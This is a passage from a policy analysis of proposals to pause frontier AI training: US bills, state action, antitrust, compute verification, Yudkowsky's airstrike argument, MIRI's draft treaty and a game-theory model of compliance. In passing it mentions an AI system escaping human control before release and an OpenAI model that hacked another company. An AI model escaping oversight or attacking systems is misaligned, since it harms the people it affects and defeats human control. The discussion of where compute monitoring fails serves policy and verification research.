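The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Compute is one of those inputs, so the center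 could presumably cap training runs.

In her office's 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors don't present it as a pause. The secretary would get that authority almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, so if the president signed it on January 1, 2027, companies could train under the old rules until July 2028.

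Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company released an advanced model. A company could still train the model and might be able to use it internally, depending on how the final text defines release. Release licensing would do little about the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, since a system might escape human control before its release.

The current version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but the July version shows how a narrow power to halt training might work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk had to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional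 order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court.

Campaigners could not use this power to obtain a moratorium, because the secretary would have to make a separate case against each model, while the argument for a pause is that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the related criticism that several recent proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe in time to act. The July bill would also have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out any power a president might have found in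 older statutes for that purpose.

The same bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes a filing requirement worded like a ban. Its draft text says a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, for companies that have by definition spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

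Only one of the AI bills discussed here, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains an outright moratorium on development. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The pause is close to what FLI asked governments for in 2023, but its end date would depend on how fast officials can write rules.

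| Bill | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator could limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Commerce secretary could block it |
| MONITOR Act | No licence needed to train | Licence needed |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Temporary suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Same |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause until rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence | Federal approval needed after the pause |

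The Sanders bill needs a more precise definition of superintelligence. The current one covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, without specifying which humans or how many tasks. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and they would examine this one closely because violators could face 20 years in prison.

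The bill also has little chance of passing the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Senators of both parties expected even the milder bills to stall, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help the bills a little, but Trump could still veto them.

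In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres rather than on training itself. A construction ban would slow the growth of compute and be easy to check, but companies could keep training in existing data centres.

Kill switch bills also differ from a training ban. Two congressmen introduced such a bill in July 2026, days after an OpenAI model hacked another company. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. The order would apply only to that system, so rival companies could keep training theirs.

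### Could California act alone?

PauseAI's proposal singles out California as a place to start. Unlike Congress, a state legislature has a general power to protect public safety and doesn't need to connect a law to interstate commerce. California could use that power now to ban large training runs within its borders, subject to the First Amendment.

Companies would then train somewhere else, since engineers in San Francisco can use chips in Texas or Tennessee. California could respond by banning the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place. It has already banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let that law stand even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Under a similar ban on models, companies would lose access to the country's largest state market for any model trained above the limit, but they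 could still train such models for use elsewhere or for their own research.

Existing state laws are much milder. Those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He has since moved somewhat closer to the position of the bill's supporters. In September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and in November the state published recommendations that include emergency shutdowns.

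Congress could also override any state halt. A bipartisan House draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). FLI and other groups objected to this kind of trade in a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September (ARI, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Those bills would leave a California pause in place, but a later Congress could still override it.

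### Why companies might prefer an order

Companies that try to slow down together without the government risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

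An antitrust case based only on the executives' public statements looks weak. Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. Companies may also campaign together for a law that would restrict competition, because the Supreme Court treats that as petitioning the government. But if the companies actually agreed to delay their next models, they would lose both defences. Customers could argue that competitors had conspired to withhold better products, and a judge might not accept safety as an excuse.

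A government order would largely remove this antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same order are not conspiring with each other. Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrower measure, an antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman of OpenAI said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

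The Defense Production Act may already offer a version of Amodei's waiver. While the relevant part is in force, companies that join a voluntary, government-supervised agreement for national defence have a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used this to coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government would have to accept that slowing AI serves national defence, which is a stretch, but less of one than using the Act to ban training. The agreement could not force companies that didn't join to stop.

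## How a ban would be enforced at home and abroad

To enforce a ban on training, governments would have to find forbidden runs, stop them, and deter countries that never agreed to the ban. Brookings argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. It said the US government was not going to raid companies and lacked the staff to check on them, so it would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, but would have no easy way to list which ones should. Nuclear programmes are easier to police because uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to work with and useful for little else, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many legal uses.

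### Finding a forbidden run

Campaigners reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, even if ordinary computing power is everywhere. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think governments could monitor production, which would make AI chips more like centrifuges than Brookings allowed.

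The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the most detailed plan for using this bottleneck. Within 120 days, each country would first register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with locations and serial numbers, and put those chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Officials would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, and inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

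Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this by accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. The operator declares which jobs used them, and inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data centre passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hamper training, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but leave existing products working, because chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text.

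Chips missing from the register could still be found through the electricity and cooling they need. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of that size, mainly by its cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and other sites with similar power use to check that none is a disguised data centre.

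Finally, a large training run involves many engineers, technicians and suppliers who could report violations, and governments can make it safer for them to come forward, although Brookings treated reliance on whistleblowers as a weakness. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum.

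Suppose a company hides 5,000 H100s in a warehouse. Sales records show it bought them, but the register does not list them. The power company sees the warehouse using about 5 megawatts, and a cooling technician reports what is inside. Together these clues justify an inspection, though none proves much alone. The inspectors would have to hurry, since 5,000 chips could pass MIRI's training limit in six days and PauseAI's in about two months. Sales records matter most because they can expose the chips before training starts.

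The table uses the same assumed chip speed as the earlier estimates. It also reflects MIRI's view of how soon governments could register clusters of each size and how much satellites would help foreign inspectors.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Registered by | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | Day 1 | Very useful |
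| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 9 to 10 months | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 8 years | Day 100 | Little use |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Year 2 | Little use |

The draft gives countries 120 days to register everything, but the schedule in its appendix runs into the second year for the smallest clusters. Many chips are also already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has found the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments should be able to find many more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

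Verification researchers are hopeful about the long run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, each of which could eventually work without the others. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Governments could use these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get around all three until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they think inspectors with physical access to data centres could often manage without those methods.

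Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their optimism does not apply to a cluster of 17 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as training gets cheaper, searching for hidden chips will fail well before monitoring registered sites or new chips does. Brookings was therefore too pessimistic about large runs but may well be right about small ones. This favours a high limit, because the 5,000 chips in the warehouse would need about 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for Aguirre's proposed ban. MIRI's lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to enforce.

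### Stopping a run that officials know about

Stopping a known training run is much easier than finding a hidden one. The partial halt at OpenAI that Altman described suggests that a company willing to obey a government order could stop its own runs. It is not evidence that inspectors could find a hidden run, because a company already knows where its runs are.

If a company refused to stop, officials could cut the power to its building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort once the chips are in registered facilities. It requires on-site inspectors, which the government did not have in 2023, as Brookings notes, but the government has hired inspectors for other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

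### Rivals that keep training

Brookings also objected that an American moratorium would not bind anyone abroad, so other countries would gain on the United States. FLI answered that six months is too short for them to catch up. That margin now looks thin, because *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think a halt in the United States alone would gain about six months. They expect a joint halt with China to gain perhaps a couple of years before some third country caught up.

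A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than these figures imply, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

PauseAI takes the risk of pausing in only one country more seriously than the Future of Life Institute did. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* warns that if one country pauses, a less cooperative one may be first to build AI as capable as people. PauseAI therefore wants a treaty and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The agency would have to approve both large training runs and the release of new models. Countries that broke the treaty would face economic sanctions and,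 in extreme cases, perhaps military intervention.

Ordinary treaties take years, and PauseAI points out that three AI safety summits produced nothing legally binding. It proposes a faster process that no country could veto. But this conflicts with its view that the United States and China are both crucial, because countries can adopt a treaty's text by majority vote but cannot make any country sign it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

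PauseAI's warning about national pauses is also in tension with its call for individual countries to act "right now". A national pause makes most sense as a short first step that shows good faith and allows time for talks. But PauseAI does not specify when a country that paused alone should resume training, which a government would want to know before it started.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike passage

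Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to declare that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

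Some readers accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and others of proposing nuclear strikes. He replied in two addenda. On 30 March 2023 he wrote that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had been open about the force a ban might require so that people could argue it was too much. He distinguished the lawful force that backs a treaty from unlawful violence, which is what people usually mean by "violence".

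On 31 March he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, so only the other country would start a nuclear exchange. He wanted governments to announce the threat well in advance, because he thinks a lack of clarity about such things started both world wars. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that a threat to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". As a precedent he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this.

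Yudkowsky's addenda fit his original wording, so it is wrong to say he called for nuclear strikes. But conventional strikes also face serious objections, starting with international law. The UN Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, and it is hard to describe a half-built data centre as an imminent attack. The Osirak strike does not help his case, because the Security Council unanimously condemned it. The Council could approve a strike on a data centre, but any permanent member could veto it, including Russia, the non-signatory in Yudkowsky's example.

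Osirak is also a poor guide to the risk of escalation, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands. Russian commanders who saw missiles heading for a data centre could not be sure that it was the only target. The intelligence behind a strike might also be wrong, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Yudkowsky answers that a clear warning makes the other side less likely to defy the threat. This is ordinary deterrence, which sometimes fails. If it did, the case for striking would depend on how dangerous the data centre was. A leader almost certain that it would kill everyone could accept a considerable risk of nuclear war to stop it, but one who put the danger at 1% would have to be far more confident that the strike would not start such a war.

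### How MIRI's draft would handle violations

The MIRI draft turns many of these ideas into treaty articles. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and both would have to consent to every decision. The council could invite other countries to its debates, but they would have no vote unless they became members.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

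Every decision needs the votes of both China and the United States, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and inspectors at the other's registered data centres. But a challenge inspection is mainly useful at an unregistered site, where there would be no inspectors.

Article XII, on force, would let any signatory with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence act without the council's prior approval. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to limit the harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a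 government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any finding against itself. Either country could also veto an inspection, but not the other's airstrike. This seems the wrong way round, since a blocked inspection might persuade a frightened government to strike.

These rules are still a clear improvement on the passage in TIME, which set out no steps to take before using force and no limits on its use. Signatories would also promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike or treat it as aggression. This partly answers the legal objection for signatories, but the promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. Against those countries, the draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many states reject.

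Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. They acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. Finke recommends only four months' notice. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so a signatory that had to wait longer could fall behind a country outside the agreement. Finke also assumes that great powers could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, the United States or China could probably leave on whatever terms it liked.

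MIRI's unanimity rule also conflicts with PauseAI's wish for a process that no country can veto. PauseAI was writing about how countries make the treaty and MIRI about how they run it, but a government that expects to lose votes later has a good reason not to join. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to PauseAI's position. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides most questions by majority, including whether to inspect a site. Majority voting would make cheating harder, but it would also let other countries order inspections of American data centres over US objections. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and it is hard to imagine that many senators voting for this one.

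### How long an agreement could hold

Gan models an agreement between two countries that have paused, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can comply or secretly resume. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1.0 from an open race. A country caught in time ends up back in the race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating rather than racing.

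The agreement can hold only while there is enough time to catch a cheater. The monitoring that both countries would pay for takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader, which is ample time to catch it. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The time needed drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold.

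The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Leader takes two months to respond | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
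| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

The model also assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive and that the leader's own chance to cheat does not change over time. An open race remains a possible outcome throughout, so the model shows only that an agreement could hold, not that it would.

A 32% chance of detection may be enough to discourage cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Yudkowsky could not accept those odds, since he thinks one success would kill everyone. But a government that agreed with him would see nothing to gain by cheating. The danger would come from a government that signed the treaty but privately thought superintelligence would be safe under its own control.

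Limits on chips would help because growing compute shortens the time to respond. MIRI's draft would let the council cap yearly chip production, and PauseAI would also pause relevant improvements in hardware. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time stops shrinking if compute stops growing. FLI's six-month pause would have fitted comfortably within the main example, but a halt lasting decades would probably have to freeze the chip supply as well as training.
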